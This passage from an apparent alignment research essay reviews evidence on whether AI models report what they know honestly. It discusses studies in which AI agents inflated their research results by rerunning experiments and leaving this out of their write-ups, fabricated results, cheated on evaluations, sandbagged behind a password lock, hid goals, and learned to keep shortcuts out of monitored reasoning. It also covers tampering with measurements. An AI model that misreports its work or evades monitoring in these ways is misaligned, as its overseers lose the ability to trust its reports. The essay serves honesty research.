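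Before training, a model's argument for a wrong answer often showed signs of being wrong, such as defending choice A at the start and choice B at the end. After training, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence was more believable. Programs became harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests. One program written after training passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the full set of tests for its problem, compared with 58.3% for the original model's attempt.

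The models were answering direct questions, but these results don't show that they knew the right answers. The researchers also tried a type of probe that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on the new models. Perhaps the probe didn't carry over to an unfamiliar kind of deception, or perhaps the models didn't know their answers were wrong. The study is good evidence that reward for approval makes errors harder to catch, but weaker evidence that it makes models misreport what they believe.

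These models are old and small. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes later experiments, presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference, in which reinforcement learning aimed at improving capabilities led language models to exploit their tasks or deceive. The habits carried over to new tasks and were more common in more capable models, even when those models had genuinely improved. This counts against the hope that the problem will disappear as models become more capable, although exploiting a flawed task doesn't always involve a false report.

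### What agents report about their own work

A model's report on its own work is a cleaner test of honesty, because the record of the work often shows what the model knew. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI gave two AI agents 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked them to invent a better way of training models. The researchers compared the results with a recent human invention that neither agent had seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for slower training. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

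Both agents reported more than this. When they struggled to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, so random variation could make a useless method look better. If chance typically moves a score by about 1 point, the best of 10 identical runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. The transcripts show that both agents recognized this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of the measures, and Sol's write-up did not mention its reruns.

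So ignorance can't explain why the agents left out the reruns. But they were writing reports, not answering a direct question such as "Did you repeat the same run to get a higher score?" Owen and Bye found that the write-ups weren't directly untrue but misled readers by leaving out that the methods did little, already existed, or both. An agent might have answered the direct question honestly, but that doesn't help a reader who has no reason to ask.

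A human simulator could produce the same reports, because a reader who saw only the best scores would conclude that the method worked. Training that rewards impressive results explains the omissions just as well, and Owen and Bye leave open whether the agents were intentionally cheating, confused or behaving incoherently. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, did better by partly rebuilding the human method, which was probably in its training data. It searched the code for the method's name but didn't mention that its own method was based on earlier work.

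R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* describes another experiment, which found a different problem. Agents spent up to six days on research questions from unpublished papers, and the papers' original authors then reviewed the results. They rejected both of the agents' papers, and one reviewer said the writing was so "dense and heavily hedged" that it hid what the agent had done. The agents included their doubts but still chose evidence selectively. They had run their drafts through several automated reviewers, and their final reports cited the most lenient one. The agents had access to the unfavorable reviews, so this again looks more like selective reporting than ignorance.

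Models also sometimes fabricate results outright. In *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, Buntz (2026) quotes documentation in which OpenAI acknowledges cases of Sol "cheating on tasks and fabricating research results." METR, which evaluates AI models, detected cheating by Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested. METR was trying to estimate the length of tasks, measured by how long they take a human, that Sol could complete with a 50% success rate. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, so METR didn't consider any of its figures reliable.

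These are current models, and their developers had already tried to make them honest. The results therefore count against even the weak form of the default claim for agents that work alone for a long time and then describe what they achieved. They are much weaker evidence about how often the same models give false answers to plain questions.

### Penalties that teach silence

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this text for signs of misbehavior. If training penalizes a model for admitting to shortcuts in this text, the model can learn to hide them instead of giving them up.

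For example, suppose a shortcut earns 1 extra point, but mentioning it in the reasoning loses 2. A model that takes the shortcut openly loses 1 point, a model that avoids it gains nothing, and a model that takes it silently gains 1. Training therefore favors taking the shortcut silently, even over avoiding it.

A model that learned silence this way could know exactly what it had done. It would stay silent because training had penalized disclosure, not because it was imitating what people believe. A reporter would have the same problem if developers treated "the diamond is gone" as bad behavior and trained it not to say so.

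*Gemini 4 Argon*, a review of the safety documents for Google's model of that name, quotes the company as saying that it avoids training directly against the systems that monitor reasoning. That may not be enough. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT* reports that training a model only to produce safe-looking answers can make its reasoning look safe too.

### Rewarding admissions instead

OpenAI has tried the opposite incentive. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that gives its usual answer and then, on request, a second output called a confession. In the confession, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainty. A separate reward model scores the confession only on honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the main answer.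 In the shortcut example, a model that takes the shortcut keeps its 1 point whether or not it confesses, and earns a further reward for admitting what it did.

In one test, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote in its reasoning that its counts might not be exact, but it labeled each sentence with the required number anyway and didn't mention the doubt in its answer. When asked directly for a confession, it admitted that it had not followed the instruction.

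Across tests designed to provoke bad behavior, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess 4.4% of the time on average. If this is a share of all responses, it is less reassuring the less often the model broke instructions. About 9% of violations went unconfessed if the model broke instructions in half of its responses, but 44% did if it broke them in only a tenth. OpenAI attributes almost all of the missed confessions to real confusion, which is a failure of accuracy rather than honesty. For example, some instructions were ambiguous, and the model hadn't noticed some of its mistakes.

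Confessions are graded too, so training might make them convincing rather than accurate. To test this, OpenAI scored both the main answers and the confessions with a weak grader that the model could exploit. The main answers got worse while their scores rose, much as in the experiments by Wen and colleagues. But the confessions became more accurate, and by the end of training the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

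OpenAI's explanation is that a true account supported by evidence is usually easier to produce than a false story good enough to get past the grader. The result is encouraging for the default claim, because a flawed grader was enough to produce honest reports. The explanation is also close to the assumption that the claim needs in general, that honesty is the easiest way to satisfy an imperfect judge. That assumption looks weakest where the false story is simple and all the visible evidence supports it, as when a flawless image shows the diamond on its pedestal. OpenAI describes the work as a proof of concept that used relatively little computation and data.

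### Honesty training on models made to lie

At Anthropic, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, compared many ways of making dishonest models more honest. They used versions of Claude in five settings:

| Setting | What the model misreports | Why |
|---|---|---|
| MASK | A fact that it states correctly without pressure | The prompt gives it a role with a reason to lie |
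| Harm Pressure | The answer to a multiple-choice question | The user implies a harmful purpose |
| Password Lock | The solution to a math problem | It learned to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contains a password |
| Secret Side Constraint | An encrypted instruction that it is following | It learned to deny having one |
| Auditing | Its goal of exploiting flaws in reward models | It learned to hide this goal |

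The researchers did not allow any method to use labels from these settings, since such labels wouldn't exist for questions that people can't check. The methods could use unrelated examples. In one, an automotive assistant had hidden instructions to play down serious safety problems, and it told a driver that a loud grinding noise from the brakes was normal. When the driver asked whether this advice had been honest, the assistant admitted in the example response that it had not been and that it was potentially dangerous.

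Fine-tuning on generic examples like this raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%. Adding a prompt that told the model to reveal its true intentions and thoughts raised it to 65%. Fine-tuning on unrelated data, such as computer code, helped much less, so the improvement didn't come only from the models forgetting how to lie. More complicated methods, including adding noise to the activations and shifting them toward honesty, did worse on average than simple training and prompting.

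The best combination reached about 80% or more in the MASK, Harm Pressure and Secret Side Constraint settings. With Password Lock, it recovered 58% of the unlocked model's performance. Progress was smallest on hidden goals, where honesty fine-tuning reached 36% and prompting alone 10%.

We can be more certain in some cases than in others that the models knew the truth. For Harm Pressure, the researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly when the user had no harmful purpose. The encrypted instruction is stronger evidence, because the model was obeying it. The evidence from Password Lock is weaker. When the researchers had the locked model continue the conversation, it described 77% of its wrong solutions as wrong, but also 40% of its correct ones. It is even harder to establish what a model knows about its own goals.

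The questions were mostly direct, and the lies came from pressure or deliberate training, not from a human simulator. The 27% doesn't estimate how honest ordinary models are, because the researchers chose situations that produced lies. Honesty training removed some of those lies, but this doesn't show that it would prevent a model from learning to imitate its evaluators.

The encrypted instruction comes closest to ARC's problem. When asked about it, one model with both honesty training and the honesty prompt replied that it had been told to "treat each moment like high drama". An overseer who couldn't read the cipher could not have worked out or confirmed this answer, so a model that only repeated its overseer's beliefs wouldn't have given it. However, the cipher only shifts each letter by a fixed number of places, so many people could break it.

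Since the training examples were all confessions, the models might also have learned to confess to everything. Wang and colleagues checked for this when they used the models to detect lies. Most of the detectors flagged only about 5% of responses to ordinary requests, and some of the flagged responses did contain errors.

### Dishonest behavior without a dishonest motive

Teaching a model to lie about something did not reliably teach it to defend the lie in other contexts. Wang and colleagues quoted each model's statements back to it in a new context and asked whether they contained falsehoods. Even without honesty training, the models recognized their own lies fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.82, where 0.5 is chance. Honesty training and prompting raised the average only to 0.88.

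This fits an argument some alignment researchers made in July 2026, that training has given current models a collection of bad habits but not a general aim of deceiving people. The models exaggerate their results, say they have finished when they haven't, and exploit graders, but when someone points this out, they often admit it and later do it again. A person covering something up would be more likely to get defensive or invent a better story.

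If that's right, developers can easily remedy the problem by asking about the work in a fresh context. It would also explain why fairly generic training helps so much. But a report can be false even without a motive. A human simulator, for example, only has to predict what people believe. IBM Research's finding that exploitative skills carry over to new tasks also makes it less likely that the habits will stay separate. And Wang and colleagues made little effort to build models that would keep up a consistent lie, so their results are weak evidence about whether longer training could produce such models.

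### Telling the model about its grader

Another approach keeps the flawed reward but describes its flaws to the model. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) add a description of the evaluator to each training prompt. At deployment, they describe a better evaluator than any used in training and hope the model behaves accordingly.

They tested this on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users. A 7-billion-parameter model saw a one-digit addition problem and a user's answer, and had to say whether the answer was correct. The reward depended on a suggestibility score s:

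| User's answer | Model calls it correct | Model calls it incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Right | The larger of 1 and s | 0 |
| Wrong | s | 1 |

When the user is wrong, agreeing gets a higher reward than honesty if the evaluator's suggestibility, s, is above 1, and a lower reward if s is below 1. In training, s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. If the values were spread evenly, they averaged 1, so a model that didn't know s would get the same average reward for agreeing with a wrong answer as for correcting it. A model that was told s could learn when honesty got the higher reward. At deployment, the prompt described an evaluator with an s of zero, which was outside the training range.

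Models trained with accurate descriptions accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% for models trained without descriptions and 47.6% for models trained with shuffled ones. Their overall accuracy was 73.8%, compared with 51.5% and 48.4%. But only six of the nine training runs produced models that clearly followed the description, while the other three stayed sycophantic.

These models were answering a direct question about arithmetic that a model of this size can almost certainly do. This failure is the closest in this section to a human simulator, because the model repeats what the user believes. The experiment shows that a model can learn to do this with one kind of evaluator and stop doing it with another. But this is an easy version of the problem, because honest answers already got higher reward from roughly half of the evaluators in training.

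In a second experiment, Harris and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model only on politically slanted writing, with each example labeled by its slant, then asked it for unbiased writing. An automated grader rated 64.8% of the results as even-handed, compared with 49.8% after training without labels and 82.0% for the original model before this training. The labels prevented a little under half of the drop. Even-handedness isn't the same as truth, so this experiment is weaker evidence about honest reporting than the arithmetic experiment.

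The method also requires developers to know how an evaluator is flawed. They can easily write "this evaluator tends to agree with the user", but they can't describe a mistake that nobody has noticed. Even then, a model might still have a useful idea of an evaluator who makes no mistakes.

### Does honesty training still count as "by default"?

A definition of "by default" that rules out any particular effort by developers to produce honesty is too strict to be useful, because even the naive training strategy involves deliberately training a model to answer questions accurately. Under that definition, most of the favorable evidence here wouldn't support the claim, because the improvements came from extra examples, a separate reward or a description of the evaluator.

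A better test is whether the method needs something that ordinary developers don't have, such as correct answers to questions that people can't check. Generic honesty training passes because it uses ordinary fine-tuning on examples that people can write and judge. Wang and colleagues note that it resembles what Anthropic already does. Honesty prompts take even less work. Both methods fit within the "modest care" that the weak form of the default claim allows.

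It is less clear whether confessions count. They need a second output, and developers must deliberately keep its reward separate from the reward for the main answer, since a single reward that penalized admissions could teach the model to stay silent. But confessions don't require hidden facts either, and they train a reporter by ordinary means, so a defender of the weak form can reasonably count them. Evaluation-conditioned training fits less well because it depends on a diagnosis of the evaluator's flaws, which developers may not have.

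If these methods count as "default", their failures must be counted too. In Anthropic's tests, which were designed to be difficult, the models were still dishonest about a third of the time under the best combination of generic training and prompting. In ordinary use, the agents that exaggerated their research came from companies that already train for honesty. Defenders of the weak form can say that modest care helps a lot and that models often tell the truth when asked the right question, but not yet that such care is reliably enough, even for work that people can check.

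## Questions that no person can answer

The experiments so far used questions whose answers somebody knew, because the experimenters needed those answers to grade the models. The default claim matters most for questions whose answers nobody knows, and there is a specific reason to doubt that success on the first kind of question carries over to the second.

### Recalling a familiar role

A language model's pretraining text contains the answers to most test questions, along with many examples of teachers, doctors and encyclopedia writers giving true answers. A little training on correct answers could therefore teach a model to answer as a knowledgeable person would. It would then also do well on harder questions that such a person could answer. But it might never have learned to put its own beliefs into words, and imitating a knowledgeable person would not help it with questions whose answers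 no person has ever known.

Christiano raised this as his biggest concern about the French test in *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) apply the same objection to the diamond in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. They expect a model simply asked whether the diamond is there to answer whether people would think so, because no text pairs that question with an answer that took superhuman understanding.

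The objection applies fully to the college science questions, because a model imitating a physicist would also answer them well. It applies less fully to the Claude models that revealed their encrypted instruction. They couldn't have recalled the instruction from text, although plenty of text shows people confessing secrets.

When a model playing an expert gets a new question, it has no memorized answer to repeat. It has to work out what to say, and its own knowledge is its best guide. If the role is "someone who knows the answer", playing it well means reporting honestly. This stops being true if the role includes human limits, which every expert in the training text had. So we need tests in which the model knows more than any human expert.

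### Silent experts at chess and Go

The games Christiano suggested would provide such tests, ideally with a model that had read nothing about the game. Developers could train a Go-playing model to answer some kinds of question, such as whether a group is alive or dead, and test it on others, such as which of two shapes is stronger. The closest experiments differ from this design in important ways.

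In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) connected a small language model to a strong chess network that outputs only moves and the chances of winning, drawing or losing. This closely matches ARC's picture of a predictor with a reporter attached. They froze both models and trained the connections between them on questions about the board, such as which pieces can give check, and then on the same questions about positions up to eight moves ahead. A program supplied the answers. They then fine-tuned the system on explanations written by GPT-5.6 Sol, followed by seven rounds on improved versions of its own explanations. A conventional chess engine filtered out explanations with worse moves.

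The finished system had an estimated rating of 2697, close to the median grandmaster's 2730 and far above the 2071 of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had written its first examples. An early version's rating fell from 1782 to 514 when the researchers replaced the chess network with a written list of the pieces, so the system was drawing on the network's knowledge of chess, not recalling chess books.

The system's explanations were less impressive. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as judge, gave them 2.76 out of 5 for using chess concepts correctly without inventing things, and gave its own explanations 3.61. A model may overrate its own writing, but the researchers accept that the weakness is real. Each round of training combined earlier explanations, and the filter checked only whether the moves were good, so invented patterns could survive from one round to the next.

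The system also chose a different move from the chess network on 53.8% of positions where at least five moves were about equally good. Bhaskar and colleagues welcome this, because it suggests that the system doesn't just copy the network's move and make up a reason for it. But it's a complication for our purposes, because when the two disagree, the system's explanation can't be a report of why the network chose its move.

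*Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (Chen, Deng and Paullada, 2026) tested whether a Go-playing language model called LoGos uses the basic term "atari" correctly. A move is atari if it leaves an opposing group one move away from capture. The test used 1,000 pairs of positions that differ in the location of a single stone, so that a move is atari in one position but not the other. LoGos got both positions right in only 14.6% of pairs, and called the move atari in both positions in 58.1%.

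These mistakes look more like ignorance than dishonesty. In positions where the move wasn't atari, playing it cut the player's chance of winning from about 49% to about 5%. When the model wrongly called the move atari and clearly preferred one of the two moves, it preferred the bad one 90.8% of the time, so its evaluation was wrong along with its words. However, only about one comparison in ten showed a clear preference. The original developers of LoGos had not rewarded correct terminology because, according to *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026), no language model understood Go terms well enough to grade it.

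Researchers who work on games mostly want explanations that help players. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026), for example, scores an explanation by whether its ideas separate good positions from bad ones in lines of play it hasn't covered, and explicitly not by whether it matches the engine's internal reasoning. This work is good evidence that a language model can draw on the knowledge of an engine that can't explain itself. It doesn't yet show whether the language model's explanations match what the engine "believes".

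### Tampered measurements

Roger and colleagues turned the SmartVault into a test they could grade. Each example is a short Python program in which a vault starts out holding a diamond, and then a protector and a robber each take several actions. Three measurements follow: whether anything in the vault is as shiny as a diamond, whether anything is as hard as one, and whether the printed list of contents includes the word "Diamond". In one example, the robber takes the diamond but leaves an equally hard rock, and the protector has already rigged the other two measurements. All three come back positive although the diamond is gone, which the researchers call a fake positive.

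The training data included 5,000 "trusted" programs, built from simple actions that never make the measurements misleading, and 20,000 "untrusted" ones that could also include trickier actions. A tenth of the untrusted programs were fake positives, but no label marked them. On the trusted programs, "the diamond is there" and "all the measurements show it" are always true together, just as the two SmartVault reporters always agree in training.

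The researchers first trained a small model to predict the measurements, then looked for a way to tell from it whether the diamond was really there. Their best method trained a probe to distinguish trusted programs from untrusted ones whose measurements contradicted each other, a sign of botched tampering. The probe then separated real positives from fake ones with an AUROC of 0.93, although it had seen no labeled fakes. Two other methods reached 0.91 and 0.89.

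All three did better than the naive strategy of fine-tuning on the trusted programs alone. It is less clear how close they came to the best possible result, because the paper says in one place that they nearly matched a probe trained on the true answers and in another that they did not.

The methods did worse on another dataset, a set of stories GPT-4 wrote about AIs told to earn a certain profit. In some stories, the AI forged a bank website and transaction records instead. The measurements were what an auditor would find by visiting the website, phoning the bank and analyzing the transactions. Probes trained only on the trusted stories had an AUROC well below 0.5, so they tended to rate forged profits as more real than genuine ones. The tampering probe did best but was far from perfect. On a third dataset, of programs that pass their visible tests but may still be wrong, no method beat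 the simple baselines.

The failure on the stories counts against the naive strategy, because it happened in a setting designed to resemble ARC's problem. But the probes were applied to a small model that had just been trained to predict the measurements, including the faked ones. This makes the predicted measurements more prominent in the model than they would be after ordinary training. A capable chatbot could also solve some of these tasks if asked directly. GPT-4's answers to a direct question supplied the correct labels for the stories.

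Another result bears on the pretraining objection. In a version of the diamond test, the researchers replaced Python's keywords and symbols with randomly chosen letters, so that the programs no longer looked like code the model had read. The methods worked about as well as before, so the model was mostly using patterns it had learned from the new data rather than recalling familiar text. But those patterns might be specific to programs generated from templates, and nobody was training an AI to evade the probes.

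Tampering may also be easier to catch than other hidden facts. If an AI fakes one camera and fails to fake another, the two recordings disagree, whereas an honest mistake usually leaves no such trace. *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization* relies on this because it argues that truth is unlikely to stand out inside a model by itself. It calls it very likely that "what humans think" will be more salient in AIs trained on human text. A reply in the discussion below the essay still calls it "totally plausible" that asking the model will work for quite powerful systems, though it might fail for an AI that designs useful proteins for reasons no person can follow.

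### Will AI concepts stay close to ours?

A reporter has a much easier job if the predictor already uses concepts like ours. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, has given the best-known argument that it will. A container of gas has an enormous number of molecules, but almost all of its effects on things elsewhere depend on a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure. Wentworth calls summaries like these natural abstractions, and expects very different minds to arrive at the same ones because they make prediction possible with limited effort. *Alignment by Default* (2020) applies the idea to human values. If a model learns the concept of human values just by predicting the world, a little further training may be enough to make that concept the model's goal.

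The argument is more convincing for diamonds than for values, since the location of a solid object affects many other things. If it's right, translation need not keep getting harder as predictors get larger. But as with truth directions, having the right concept isn't enough, because what people believe is also a useful summary, and the model might learn to report that instead.

Huh and colleagues offered experimental support in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). They compared how vision models represent pictures with how language models represent the matching captions. The two sets of representations were more similar when the language models were better. The researchers proposed that capable models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

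One way to measure this is to take a caption, find its ten nearest neighbors in the language model, and count how many of their matching pictures are also among the ten nearest neighbors of the caption's own picture in the vision model. With 1,024 pairs, chance gives an overlap of about 1%. Other measures compare the whole arrangement of points at once, and these can be misleading. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that wider networks look more alike on such measures even when their representations are unrelated. Deeper networks do too, because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs to choose from.

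Their correction is to shuffle the captions many times, so that they no longer match the pictures, and record the similarity that remains. If τ is a score that only 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceed, the corrected score is

(observed score − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if this is negative. An observed similarity of 0.30 shrinks to about 0.07 if τ is 0.25. After this correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one global measure. For neighbor overlap it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree on which things are near each other, but not on how far apart they are.

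Other researchers still disagree about how much converges:

- Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that correcting the best match over layers can itself remove a real global trend, so the question remains open.
- *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, and extends it to the human brain, but finds no consensus on what the models are converging to.
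- *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random parameters were more alike (0.864) than trained ones (0.612), so part of the similarity comes from shared design. The trained models were also most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed.

Agreement about neighbors gives modest support to the default claim, because it suggests that models group everyday things in similar ways. But a reporter needs a specific feature that matches a particular human concept, even in strange cases. The models in these comparisons also learned from pictures and captions that people made, which may be why they agree.

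AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, so it is a better guide to what happens without human examples. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted chess concepts from it that seem to go beyond human knowledge. Four top grandmasters studied positions that illustrated these concepts, and all four got better at solving such positions. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) describes the concepts as alien but learnable. But Schut and colleagues were looking for concepts they could teach, so we can't infer from their success how many others AlphaZero has that nobody could learn.

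ARC's worry could apply even to an AI whose concepts mostly match ours, if other machinery does some of the predicting. Suppose a predictor tracks the diamond as an object in ordinary scenes, but switches to a finer description of light and matter when a plan does something unusual to the room. A reporter that learned to read the "diamond" feature would be right in every ordinary scene, but in the unusual one that feature might still indicate that the diamond is there after the finer description shows it leaving the building. Natural abstractions and shared neighborhoods don't rule this out, because both concern how models represent typical things, and a search over plans finds atypical ones.

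### Using a proof checker as the answer key

Mathematics now offers a test with fewer of these problems. AI models have begun to settle questions that mathematicians had failed to answer. Some of their proofs are in a formal language such as Lean, which lets a computer check every step. Experimenters can therefore ask a model for its opinion on a statement while no person knows whether it is true, and learn the answer later from a checked proof. The proof checker takes the place of the bilingual speakers in Christiano's French test.

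Such a test could work like this:

1. Train a model to state its confidence in mathematical claims, using only claims that mathematicians can already judge.
2. Collect precise statements that nobody has settled, and ask mathematicians how likely each one is to be true.
3. Ask the model the same question, before it or anyone else has a proof.
4. Have AI systems search for proofs and disproofs, and keep the statements that the checker settles.
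5. Compare the model's stated confidence with the results and with the mathematicians' estimates.

The most informative statements are those that experts get wrong. Suppose mathematicians give each of 50 statements an 80% chance of being true, and half turn out to be false. We can score a forecast by the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counting true as 1 and false as 0, so lower is better. A human simulator says 80% every time and scores

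0.5 × (0.2)² + 0.5 × (0.8)² = 0.34,

which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by always saying 50%. A model that gives 90% to the true statements and 20% to the false ones scores 0.025. No simulator of present-day mathematicians could do that, and neither could a model recalling answers from text.

A bad score is harder to interpret, because the model may not know the answer. The experimenters would need some other sign of what it believes. They could reward it for any checked proof or disproof and watch how it spends a fixed amount of computing time. If it tells people that a statement is probably true but spends nearly all its time trying to refute it, that suggests its report doesn't match its belief. This isn't conclusive, since looking for a counterexample sometimes takes less computing time than looking for a proof.

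If developers trained the model's confidence on machine-checked results in the first step, they would be rewarding it for being right about things people don't know. The experiment would then no longer test the naive strategy, though such training might be an excellent way to get honest mathematics. The statements would also have to be replaced constantly, because later models will be trained on the proofs.

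The test has two limits even if everyone follows the rules. It covers only statements that AI systems settle, which are probably the ones they understand best. And a checker verifies the formal statement it receives, so a person still has to confirm that it matches the meaning of the original question.

### What mathematics leaves out

A good result would be strong evidence that models can report knowledge no person has, at least in mathematics. The SmartVault favors the human simulator more than mathematics does, for two reasons. People fooled by a fake image don't know that they can't answer the question, while mathematicians know which problems are open. A plan that fakes the camera footage also gets a better rating if the reporter treats the footage as real, and no planner benefits in this way when a model misreports a theorem.

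Many important questions have no formal version. We can't use a proof checker to find out whether a sensor reading is genuine, whether a user has understood a risk, or whether a plan would leave people worse off. Experimenters can stage such cases and record the truth, but then at least one person knows the answer.

The same is true of questions about the model's own conduct. The *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) changed words in a model's answer while the model was still writing it. In all 19 models, the text after the change became more surprising to the model, yet almost none reported that anyone had interfered. When they mentioned the oddity, they attributed it to something innocent, such as a typo or a joke. This might be a failure to report something the models knew, although surprise at a word isn't the same as a belief that somebody swapped it, and a typo is a reasonable guess for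 a model trained on a lot of human writing.

Anthropic researchers got openly available models to lie in 12 settings, then trained the same models to answer whether they had lied. The models' AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on familiar kinds of lie, but reached only about 0.70 to 0.75 on kinds that the training had left out. So honesty about one sort of misconduct carried over only partly to another, even though the experimenters knew the right answer every time. Larger models that were simply asked whether they had lied often did better than the specially trained ones.
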